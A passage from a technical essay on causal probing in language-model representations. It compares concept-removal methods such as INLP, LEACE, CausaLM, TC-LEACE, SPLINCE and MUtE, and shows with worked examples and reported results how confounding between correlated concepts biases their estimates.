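The errors for individual reviews can be larger than the average error. INLP's estimate is −1 for a review that praises both food and service, and +1 for one that praises the food but criticises the service. LEACE's estimate is −0.6 for both.

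The choice of method matters more if the model predicts only the sign of its output. Mean projection and LEACE keep the sign of every output in this example, so no prediction would change and amnesic probing would correctly find no effect. INLP would reduce the model's accuracy to chance. If the data were less tidy, some outputs would be close enough to zero for a shift of 0.6 to change their sign.

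### The average estimate is the observed difference

The three methods agree on −0.6 because they all equalise the class means. Suppose the model's output is linear, N(x) = a · x + b, and the vectors have mean zero. Let r(x) be the treated vector. By the theorem in *LEACE*, the treated vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean. All three methods leave the overall mean at zero, so each class mean is also zero.

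The average of a linear output over a class is the output at the class mean. After the treatment, this is b for every class. Before the treatment, b was the model's average output over all the reviews. For reviews in which concept C has the value c, the average estimate is therefore

E[N(r(x)) − N(x) | C = c] = E[N(x)] − E[N(x) | C = c]

The right-hand side doesn't contain r. It is the model's average output over all reviews minus its average over reviews with the value c. Anyone could calculate it from the original predictions without removing anything. In the example, it is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

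Subtracting the average estimate for bad food from the one for good food gives

E[N(x) | bad food] − E[N(x) | good food]

which is −1.2 in the example. This is also CONEXP's estimate for a change from good food to bad, and CONEXP makes no attempt to hold anything else fixed. For this comparison, the vectors don't even have to be centred, because any shift in the overall mean affects both classes equally and cancels out.

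Retraining the model's last layer on the treated vectors, as Abraham and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. A new linear layer also has the same average output for every class. If it has a constant term and is fitted to the original outputs by least squares, its overall average output equals the original average, so the identity holds exactly.

The identity has limits because INLP only approximately equalises the class means and can stop before they are equal. Many models also turn linear scores into probabilities, and the average probability in a class depends on more than the class mean. INLP's estimates also vary between reviews, whereas CONEXP gives the same estimate for every review. The two methods can therefore score differently on CEBaB, even though neither controls for confounders.

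If the model uses both concepts, the true effect and the confounding add up. Suppose the output is af + cs, with food and service related as before. Setting food to zero while keeping service fixed would change the output by −a for a review with good food. The average estimate is instead

−(a + 0.6c)

The extra term, −0.6c, is omitted-variable bias. It exaggerates the effect of food when both concepts push the output in the same direction, and can hide that effect when they push in opposite directions. For example, if the output is 0.6f − s, its average is zero for both good and bad food, so the average estimate is zero even though the model uses food. Confounding can therefore cause false negatives as well as false positives.

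This may partly explain why INLP did well on direction in CEBaB despite having no confounder control. Good food and good service both raise the predicted rating, so a positive correlation between them would change the size of the estimates but not their sign. CEBaB may also contain less confounding than ordinary reviews. Its training set includes only one version of each review, which may have been edited, and changing a single aspect probably weakens the natural correlations between aspects.

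The estimate also can't depend on why food and service are correlated. Suppose good food puts customers in a good mood, which makes the waiters friendlier. Improving the food would then improve the service too. The effect of food would no longer be zero under LIBERTy's definition, which includes such consequences. But the vectors and the model's outputs could be the same as before, in which case INLP would still give −0.6.

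### Guarding food damages service

Even a better removal method could not hide food and leave service intact. If a linear layer could still compute s exactly from the treated vectors, the two food classes would have different means, because s averages 0.6 for good food and −0.6 for bad food. Food would therefore not be guarded, and a classifier that predicted good food whenever the service was good would still be right 80% of the time.

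If food is guarded, every linear function of the treated vectors has the same average for good food and bad food. None of these functions can equal s, so the model has lost some of the information it was using about service.

LEACE loses as little as possible in this example. It preserves s − 0.6f, the only part of s that is uncorrelated with food, which explains 64% of the variance in s. INLP preserves none of this part. When food and service agree in 90% of reviews instead of 80%, LEACE can preserve only 36% of the variance in s.

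Amnesic probing requires removing a concept completely without removing anything else. When the concept is correlated with something else the model uses, no linear method can fully do both, and collecting more data or fitting the projection better doesn't help. The same problem arose for fairness in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons. There, the user may want to remove the correlated information, because a classifier could otherwise use it as a proxy for gender. But if the aim is to find out whether the model uses gender, removing the proxies makes the result ambiguous.

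### Probes use correlated features even when they don't need them

In the food example, INLP's first classifier used only food, and the damage began in the second round. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the damage can begin in the first round, even if the concept's own features are enough to predict the concept perfectly.

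They assume that the representation keeps the features that change with the concept in separate coordinates from the features that serve the main task. This should make probing as easy as possible, since the probe can reach 100% accuracy using only the concept's features. They call a probe that does so "clean".

A small example shows why a support vector machine may not choose the clean probe. Let the first coordinate represent gender and the second profession. Two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate is positive for women and negative for men, so the clean probe, which has weight vector (1, 0), classifies everyone correctly. The closest points are a distance of 1 from its boundary.

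Tilting the weight vector to (1, 1) leaves the probe right about everyone, but all four people are now about 1.41 from the boundary. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, so it learns the tilted probe. This probe uses profession even though that doesn't improve its accuracy. Profession is also uncorrelated with gender here, since each gender has one person in each profession.

Kumar and colleagues generalise this in a lemma about margin points, the points closest to the clean probe's boundary. If the main-task features alone can separate the concept's two values among these points, the maximum-margin probe always gives those features some weight. Tilting the weight vector towards them by a small angle θ reduces the contribution of the concept's own features by a share of only about θ²/2, while the main-task features add an amount proportional to θ. For a small enough angle, the gain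 is larger than the loss, so the margin grows. Points further from the boundary don't prevent the tilt, because a small enough tilt still leaves them outside the margin.

If the concept occupies a single coordinate, the condition is also necessary. This explains why INLP's first classifier was clean in the food example. All the reviews were equally close to the boundary, and service and food differed in a fifth of them, so service could not separate the margin points.

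A few exceptions can break this condition, but it may still hold in practice. If a representation has hundreds of coordinates and there are only a few margin points, the main-task features may separate those points by chance. The result also extends beyond support vector machines because, as Kumar and colleagues note, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

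Mean projection avoids this problem. In the gender example, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection deletes the gender coordinate and leaves profession untouched. The problem in the lemma therefore comes from how INLP chooses its directions, whereas the conflict between removing information about food and preserving information about service affects every linear removal method.

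### One projection can make a fair classifier unfair

Once a probe uses both kinds of features, projecting out its direction mixes them. In the gender example, projection along (1, 1) moves a person with gender coordinate g and profession coordinate p to

((g − p)/2, (p − g)/2)

Suppose the main-task classifier uses only the second coordinate. Before the projection, that coordinate is p, so the classifier's score does not depend on gender. After the projection, it is (p − g)/2, so the score depends on gender too. For example, a man at (−3, 1) and a new woman at (3, 1) both score 1 before the projection. Afterwards, the man scores 2 and the woman scores −1, so the classifier assigns them different professions.

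Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the first probe gives weight to both main-task and concept features, one round of INLP makes the main-task coordinates depend on the concept and vice versa. Later rounds can't reverse this, because each projection permanently discards a direction. If the probe uses only main-task features, the first round damages those and leaves the concept intact, though Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely.

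They also prove that each round shortens the vectors as long as the new direction isn't a combination of the earlier ones, so enough rounds can reduce every vector to zero. In the gender example, this takes only two rounds. After the first projection, a classifier along (1, −1) can still identify the gender of three of the four people, so INLP removes that direction too and moves everyone to the origin. This deletes all the information about profession, even though profession was uncorrelated with gender.

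The claim about many rounds is less worrying if you stop as soon as new classifiers do no better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues found in their own experiments on real text that the vectors became shorter but did not shrink to zero. They suggest this is because the representations also contained features unrelated to the concept, which INLP does not target.

### Tests on classifiers trained not to use the concept

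The proofs rely on strong assumptions about the representation, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They trained classifiers that should not use a given concept, then applied INLP to remove it. If INLP removed only the concept, the classifiers' predictions should not change.

They trained such a classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept. For instance, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between two sentences without using any examples that had negation words such as "never" in the second sentence, so it couldn't learn that these words often signal a contradiction. They then trained INLP on data in which the concept and the main task were correlated, and kept the main-task classifier fixed, as in amnesic probing. They measured the correlation by the share of examples in which the two labels agree, where 0.5 means no correlation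 and 1 means they always agree.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept removed | Final accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text | 50% at every level of correlation |
| MultiNLI | Do the two sentences contradict each other? | Negation words | About 50%, except with no correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except with no correlation |
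| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred partly from dialect | Below 60%, except with no correlation |

On the three real datasets, the same number of projections lowered accuracy much less when the labels were uncorrelated, so the loss came mainly from which directions INLP removed rather than how many. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, which suggests that too many rounds also lowered it. But accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

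Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion in these cases. Checking first that a probe can detect the concept would not have prevented the mistake. On MultiNLI and the synthetic text, probes on the clean classifiers' representations predicted the concept's label with about 50% accuracy when the concept and main-task labels were uncorrelated. Their accuracy rose with the correlation because they could predict the concept's label from the main-task features.

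Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by testing the probes on the examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. A probe that relies on main-task features should do badly on these. They compared its accuracy with that of a clean probe and defined a spuriousness score,

score = |1 − (probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy)|

which is 0 if the two are equally accurate and 1 if the probe gets every such example wrong. On the synthetic text, the score came close to 1 in the early rounds of INLP.

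Stopping early does not reliably solve the problem. In the synthetic text, the researchers changed a text's length by adding or removing a meaningless filler word and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. At a correlation of 0.8, the change was about 25% when the classifier's accuracy first dropped. This was more than before INLP, so stopping at that point would have left a classifier that depended more on the unwanted concept than the original did. This is the mixing that the theorem predicts. When the researchers retrained the last layer after each round, the change was about 10%. Retraining also reduced the loss of accuracy, but on the three datasets shown, accuracy still fell by more than 20% at correlations above 0.8.

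The experiments have some weaknesses. A classifier that saw no negation words in training may still respond to them, and the researchers could not check this directly on real text. They also trained each probe for only one pass over the real data, at a low learning rate, whereas Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines. A briefly trained probe may rely more on the easiest features to learn, so the damage may be larger or smaller in normal use.

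Kumar and colleagues recommend their approach as a general check, since a removal method should not change a classifier that never used the concept. The check is reasonable for a method meant to measure reliance, but the equal-means identity shows that guarding must fail it in some cases. If a classifier's linear output has different averages for the concept's two values, for whatever reason, guarding must change the output to make those averages equal.

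They also conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. In their experiments, adversarial training also failed, making classifiers that initially didn't use the concept rely on it. The lemma doesn't apply to LEACE, which trains no probe, but LEACE still can't remove a concept without affecting the features correlated with it.

### Ravfogel's reply and the two controls

Ravfogel, who led the development of INLP, has accepted that it is based on correlation rather than causation, and that in some cases the directions it finds differ substantially from the true ones. But he maintains that INLP and RLACE work in practice, and points out that amnesic probing includes ways to test how robust the removed directions are. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, giving the example of a word's position in a sentence, which is correlated with its grammatical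 function.

The reply is more convincing for debiasing, where removing correlated information can help, than for measuring reliance. The equal-means identity holds for any arrangement of points, provided the output is linear and the removal succeeds. The resulting bias occurs whenever the concept is correlated with something else that affects the output. Whether amnesic probing can detect this bias depends on its two controls.

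The random-direction control can't detect this problem in the food example. Suppose the vector has 98 more coordinates of unrelated noise, and INLP again removes food and service in two rounds. Removing two random directions out of 100 shrinks the service part of the output by only 2% on average, so the average output for reviews with good food changes by −0.012, compared with −0.6 for INLP. Elazar and colleagues take a result like this to mean that INLP removed directions that matter to the main task. It did here, but the direction that matters is service. The control can rule out general damage from deleting dimensions, but it can't show which of two correlated concepts the model uses.

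The selectivity control, which gives the model the correct labels for the removed concept and retrains its last layer, is more informative. In the example, INLP leaves no information about service. With the food labels restored, the new layer can do no better than predict good service whenever the food is good, which is right 80% of the time. The original model was right every time, so the control correctly shows that INLP removed something besides food.

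But it becomes less sensitive as the confounding gets stronger. If food and service agreed in 98% of reviews, restoring the food labels would bring accuracy back to 98%, which a researcher could easily mistake for a full recovery. Yet the estimated effect of food would average −0.96 for reviews with good food, even further from the true value of zero.

With LEACE, the control fails at any level of correlation in this example. The treated vector still contains s − 0.6f, so once the retrained layer also has f, it can add 0.6f and recover s exactly. The same works after mean projection, with an additional rescaling. Performance recovers completely, as if the removal had affected only food, even though the average estimate was −0.6. BERT's accuracy also recovered almost fully when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels after applying LEACE or mean projection. This is good evidence that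 the methods removed little information beyond what the labels could replace, but it doesn't show that the earlier drop in accuracy came from the intended concept rather than a confounder.

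## Methods that hold other concepts fixed

INLP uses labels for only one concept, so it can't separate food from whatever correlates with it. The alternatives all need additional data, usually labels for the confounder or edited versions of the text. The earlier model that ignores food is a simple way to test whether these methods do better. Its output is the service coordinate s, which agrees with the food coordinate f in 80% of reviews. A method that holds service fixed should find that food has no effect.

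### Regression on every labelled concept

The S-Learner, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested on restaurant reviews, doesn't use the model's vectors at all. It fits a regression that predicts the model's output from the labels of all the concepts. To estimate the effect of changing a review's food from c to c′, it predicts the output twice, changing the food label and leaving every other label alone:

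Effect = E(food = c′, other labels) − E(food = c, other labels)

Here E is the fitted regression. In the example, a linear regression on both labels gives food a weight of 0 and service a weight of 1, so it correctly estimates that food has no effect. If service were unlabelled, a regression on food alone would give food a weight of 0.6 and estimate that changing good food to bad lowers the output by 1.2, as CONEXP does.

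The method also needs reviews in which the concepts have different labels. If food and service had the same label in every review, a weight of 1 on food would fit as well as a weight of 1 on service, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. If the labels matched in 98% of reviews, the choice between the two weights would depend on the remaining 2%. The S-Learner also gives the same estimate for any two reviews with the same labels, even if one praises the food faintly and the other lavishly.

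### Training a model to forget one concept and remember another

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, control for confounders inside the representation. Their running example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of political commentary. A writer's adjectives depend on which politician the article is about, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives also compares articles about different politicians. To isolate the adjectives, they want a representation that hides the adjectives but still shows who the article is about. The method has four steps:

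1. Draw a diagram of the concepts that produce the text and how they influence each other. Choose the treated concept, whose effect is in question, and the control concepts, which might confound it.
2. Copy BERT and attach two extra classifiers, one for the treated concept and one for the control concept.
3. Continue BERT's ordinary training with both classifiers in place.
4. Train a new main-task classifier on the resulting encoder and compare its predictions with those of the original classifier.

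The loss in the third step is

L = L_words + L_next + L_control − λ L_treated

The first two terms are BERT's usual losses, for predicting hidden words and for judging whether one sentence follows another. The third rewards the encoder for keeping the control concept predictable. The fourth has a minus sign, so it rewards the encoder for making the treated concept hard to predict, while the classifier for that concept keeps learning to predict it. Earlier adversarial methods also used this gradient reversal, but here it comes before training on the main task, so the two objectives don't directly conflict.

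To test the estimates, Feder and colleagues used templates to generate 33,738 sentences about people's moods, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym." Replacing "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he" gives the true effect of gender on a classifier that predicts the mood. Replacing "Sara" with "Nia" gives the effect of race. They measured an effect by adding the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For example, if the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6. They also varied how strongly gender or race correlated with mood in the data.

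| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

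CausaLM's estimates were all within 0.04 of the true effect, while INLP's were much too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because INLP does not preserve the control concepts, but confounding is unlikely to be the main reason. In the fourth row, race has almost no correlation with mood, and the researchers designed the sentences to have no further confounders, yet INLP's estimate is about 42 times the true effect. General damage to the vectors seems more likely. The measure adds up absolute changes, so any disturbance counts as an effect, and the team ran INLP with its default settings and reported no random-direction control. CONEXP's low figures may be partly due to its comparing group averages, in which opposite changes cancel.

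For the same reason, these results provide little evidence of whether CausaLM can control for confounders. If the sentences contain no confounding, there is nothing for the control term to prevent. The published training curves for gender come from a version without that term, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the estimates do too.

Two experiments on product and film reviews come closer to a real test. In the first, the treated concept was adjectives and the control was the other parts of speech. Deleting every adjective from the test reviews changed the predictions by 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634 in three versions of the data, and CausaLM's estimates were 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603. In the second, the treated concept was a topic common in film reviews. Adding a second control topic lowered the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 in one version and hardly changed it in another. Feder and colleagues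 attribute the decrease to confounding that the first control had missed, but they had no true effect to compare the estimates with.

When the treated and control concepts are strongly correlated, the last two terms of the loss conflict. In the example, an encoder that keeps service predictable also lets a classifier guess food with 80% accuracy, so it can't fully satisfy both terms. λ sets the compromise, and there is no way to tell from the data which value gives the right causal effect. Feder and colleagues recommend checking that new classifiers can still predict the control concept but not the treated one. In their experiments, accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points, while accuracy on gender and adjectives fell to slightly above chance.

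Like INLP, CausaLM can also only remove a concept, so it compares a sentence about a woman with a representation that has no gender, whereas the true effect comes from changing the woman to a man. Like the S-Learner, it controls only for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. On CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues controlled only for the confounder most correlated with each aspect, and CausaLM estimated the direction of effects less accurately than INLP. Feder and colleagues answer the complaint about assumptions by arguing that every explanation method relies on them, and that a diagram at least states them openly, so others can dispute them.

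### Removing a concept within groups

A linear projection can also use labels for the confounder. INLP's within-class variant did this by training each gender classifier on examples from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a version of LEACE based on the same principle.

He and colleagues were concerned about privacy. Hospitals can share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train classifiers to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors may also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. In their dataset of 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube. They want to hide only the information about the tube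 that the vectors provide beyond the diagnosis.

They prove that this aim conflicts with ordinary guarding. Let X be the vector, Z the attribute to hide, and q the share of patients with the diagnosis. The covariance between X and Z splits into three parts:

Σ_XZ = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances within the groups without and with the diagnosis, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each group with a tube, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' mean vectors. Guarding the whole dataset requires the sum to be zero, and guarding within each group requires c₀ and c₁ to be zero. Both can hold only if the third part is also zero, so either tubes are equally common in the two groups or the groups have the same mean vector. In the second case, no linear classifier could predict the diagnosis from the vectors with a lower loss than a constant prediction.

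TC-LEACE removes c₀ and c₁ by erasing at most two directions and leaves the third part unchanged. The user needs labels for both concepts to fit the map but not to apply it to new vectors. After ordinary LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable from the vectors among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who had only the vectors identified tubes less accurately than someone who knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE left about as much of this within-diagnosis information as LEACE did, and it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE.

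Although He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE for privacy, it also gives the right answer in the restaurant example. Among reviews with the same service, only the food coordinate varies, so TC-LEACE removes that direction, mapping (f, s) to (0.6s, s). The model's output is still s, so the estimated effect of food is zero. Food can still be predicted with 80% accuracy because service remains in the vector.

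If the model does use food, the estimates are harder to interpret. Suppose the output is af + cs, so changing food from bad to good raises it by 2a. Among reviews with good service, TC-LEACE changes the output by −0.4a if the food is good and by +1.6a if it is bad. The difference between these two changes is 2a, the effect of changing the food, although neither change alone equals that effect.

However, getting this number doesn't require a projection. Among reviews with good service, the model's average output is a + c for good food and −a + c for bad food, and the difference is also 2a. The argument that reduced INLP's average estimate to an observed difference applies within each group, where service is constant. Removal within groups therefore controls for a confounder in the same way as comparing the model's average outputs among reviews that share the same value of the confounder. Both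 methods require labels for the confounder, and each group must contain reviews with good food and reviews with bad food.

### Preserving the covariance with another concept

SPLINCE, by Holstege and colleagues, also uses labels for a second concept but still guards the whole dataset. It adds a condition to the one that defines LEACE:

P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

Among all the maps that remove a concept Z and preserve another concept Y, SPLINCE uses the one that moves the vectors least. Such a map exists unless the vectors' covariances with Y and Z share a direction, in which case removing Z also removes part of Y.

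Holstege and colleagues tested it on three Llama language models with prompts about people in different professions. For each prompt, they measured how much more likely the model was to continue with "he" than with "she". A profession can lean male or female through stereotypes, as "plumber" does, or through its meaning, as "waitress" does. They gave each profession a score for each kind of association and estimated the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

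| Model | Treatment | Factor for stereotype | Factor for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the influence of meaning than LEACE in every model. This is an improvement for debiasing, but SPLINCE did not hold the influence of meaning fixed. It increased the factor by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and reduced it by 29% in Llama 3. The condition preserves how the vectors vary with the label, but the model's output also depends on what its last layer computes from them. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLINCE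 should do better than LEACE, and report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

SPLINCE doesn't provide a causal estimate either. In the restaurant example, removing food while preserving the covariance with service changes the output from s to (s − 0.6f)/0.64. For reviews with good food, the new output is 0.625 if the service is good and −2.5 if it is bad. The new output averages zero over these reviews, so the average estimated effect is again −0.6. Any method that guards food must give this estimate for a linear output, whatever else it preserves. Food also remains perfectly detectable among reviews with the same service, in line with He and colleagues' theorem.

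### Deleting a concept compared with changing it

The methods so far try to remove a concept with less damage to other information. Canby and colleagues argue that removal itself is the problem. They point out that earlier evidence against causal probing, including that of Kumar and colleagues, came from linear removal methods, but critics had used it to reject interventions on representations in general. They therefore compared removal with methods that give a concept a new value, using subject-verb agreement in BERT.

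They scored each intervention with probes that took no part in it. The scores use the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which for a two-valued concept is simply the difference in the probability of one value. Completeness measures how close the probe's probabilities come to a goal. When the intervention sets a new value, the goal is certainty about that value:

Completeness = 1 − distance to the goal

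When the intervention removes a concept with k values, the goal is equal probability for every value, and the formula becomes

Completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × distance to the goal

Suppose the subject is singular and, after an intervention, the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%. If the aim was to make the subject plural, completeness is 0.1. If the aim was to remove number, the distance from 50% is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is calculated from the other probe, which predicts the number of the noun nearest the verb:

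Selectivity = 1 − (change in the probabilities / largest possible change)

A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity, and one that destroys everything may have high completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. They call it reliability:

Reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

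The comparison included three non-linear methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which researchers originally developed to fool image classifiers. Each method uses a small neural network trained to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. The method changes the vector so that the network predicts the opposite, without changing any coordinate by more than a set amount. FGSM changes the vector in one step, PGD takes 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table shows the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

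| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

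INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still assigned a probability of about 83% on average to either singular or plural. No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers.

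Canby and colleagues' argument rests mainly on comparing INLP with AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to set a new value instead of deleting the old one. They conclude that the poor scores come from deletion rather than from the directions. Their explanation is that no English sentence matches a vector that encodes no grammatical number, which is also the reason to doubt the completeness scores for removal.

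The argument is convincing about completeness, but it does not show that changing a concept avoids confounding. AlterRep had lower selectivity than INLP, and it inherits any confounders that INLP's classifiers picked up. In the restaurant example, INLP's second classifier uses good service to predict good food, so when AlterRep changes food to bad, it also makes the service coordinate negative. With α = 1, which keeps the size of each component, the model's output becomes −1 for every review. The average change for reviews with good food is −1.6, further from zero than the −0.6 from deletion.

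The selectivity score might not reveal this in practice, because it measures damage to only one other concept, the nearer noun's number. A researcher who wants to rule out a particular confounder needs a probe for it, trained on data in which it is independent of the target concept. Canby and colleagues trained their probes this way, but this again requires labels for both concepts.

### Matching one group's vectors to another's

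*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a single method both to remove a concept and to change its value. To erase the concept, it applies a separate reversible map to each class, giving all the classes the same distribution, so even non-linear classifiers can't predict the concept from the erased vectors. To change a vector's class, it applies the original class's map and then the reverse of the target class's map. An input and its changed version therefore have the same erased vector.

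With one coordinate, the procedure matches ranks. A value higher than 90% of those for men becomes the value higher than 90% of those for women. With many coordinates, MUtE repeatedly rotates the space and matches each coordinate in turn. The first round aligns the class medians, so most of the change is a shift from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. When MUtE is applied, a classifier has to predict each vector's class, and the vectors it misclassifies go through the wrong map.

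The method keeps a vector's relative position within its class fixed, which is not the same as holding other concepts fixed. If female nurses are more common than male nurses, the vectors for men and women differ partly because of profession, and matching the two distributions reproduces that difference. In the ideal case, the changed vectors for men have exactly the same distribution as the vectors for women. A model's average output on them then equals its average output for women, so the estimated average effect is the difference between the two groups' average outputs, including any part due to confounding. This holds for any model, whereas the same result for removal methods required a linear output. In the restaurant example, the estimated effect of changing good food to bad would be −1.2.

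Saillenfest uses a separate model to turn changed vectors for short biographies back into text, which shows how such changes appear in words. With MUtE, 85% of the gendered words had the intended gender, compared with 65% for a linear method that matches the two groups' means and covariances. But MUtE also altered other facts. In one biography, a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina became a woman whose college was in South Carolina and whose doctorate came from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

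Turning vectors into text introduces errors, so Saillenfest also decoded the vectors of biographies in which only the gendered words had been swapped. These scored 78.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the correct text, compared with 60.5 for the linear method and 32.9 for MUtE. Saillenfest argues that the linear method scored well partly because it left much of the text unchanged, including words it should have altered. Still, MUtE's low score means that a change in a model's prediction could come from the altered universities as easily as from gender.

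MUtE is more useful for fairness. Training a profession classifier on both the original vectors and their changed versions reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.171 to 0.105 and lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. MUtE handles only one concept at a time, requires that concept to have separate classes, and works best when changing the concept amounts to a simple shift.

### Editing the text

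The most direct way to hold everything else fixed is to edit the text and run the unchanged model on both versions. A careful edit preserves even concepts that nobody has named or labelled, which no label-based method can do, but such edits are hard to make.

Templates like those of Feder and colleagues give precise control, but their sentences are artificial, and replacing "Sara" with "Dan" also changes anything else associated with the names. Automatic deletion works on ordinary text for some concepts. Feder and colleagues deleted adjectives, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table", though this sometimes makes a sentence ungrammatical. Deletion fails for broader concepts. A classifier can probably still identify the politician an article is about after the name is deleted, and removing the topic of a review means writing a different review.

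People can make subtler edits, as they did for CEBaB, but they often have to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect. Abraham and colleagues measured how different each rewrite was from its original on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most common differences were around 0.28 and 0.77. The tone or level of detail can change even when the labels for the other aspects stay the same. In the pair about Shorebreak, the edit to the ambiance reversed the reviewer's whole opinion.

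Language models make such rewrites easy to produce. The approach worked well for Gat and colleagues on CEBaB but poorly in Toker and colleagues' tests against a known causal model. A language model trained on ordinary text, where good food and good service tend to appear together, may improve both when asked to improve one. An explanation based on its rewrites can then reintroduce the correlation the edit was meant to break.

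Researchers can also use approximate edits as training data. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), a second model learns to reproduce the studied model's outputs on the original texts and on edited texts that approximate their counterfactuals. The quality of these edits limits how accurately the second model can learn a concept's effect.

Comparing two texts shows how a concept affects the output but not which layer carries the information. Interchange interventions, which Canby and colleagues describe as a related approach, show both. They use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept to find the part of the vector that encodes it, then swap that part between inputs. Causal probing became attractive partly because it doesn't need such pairs, and INLP needs only ordinary examples labelled for a single concept.
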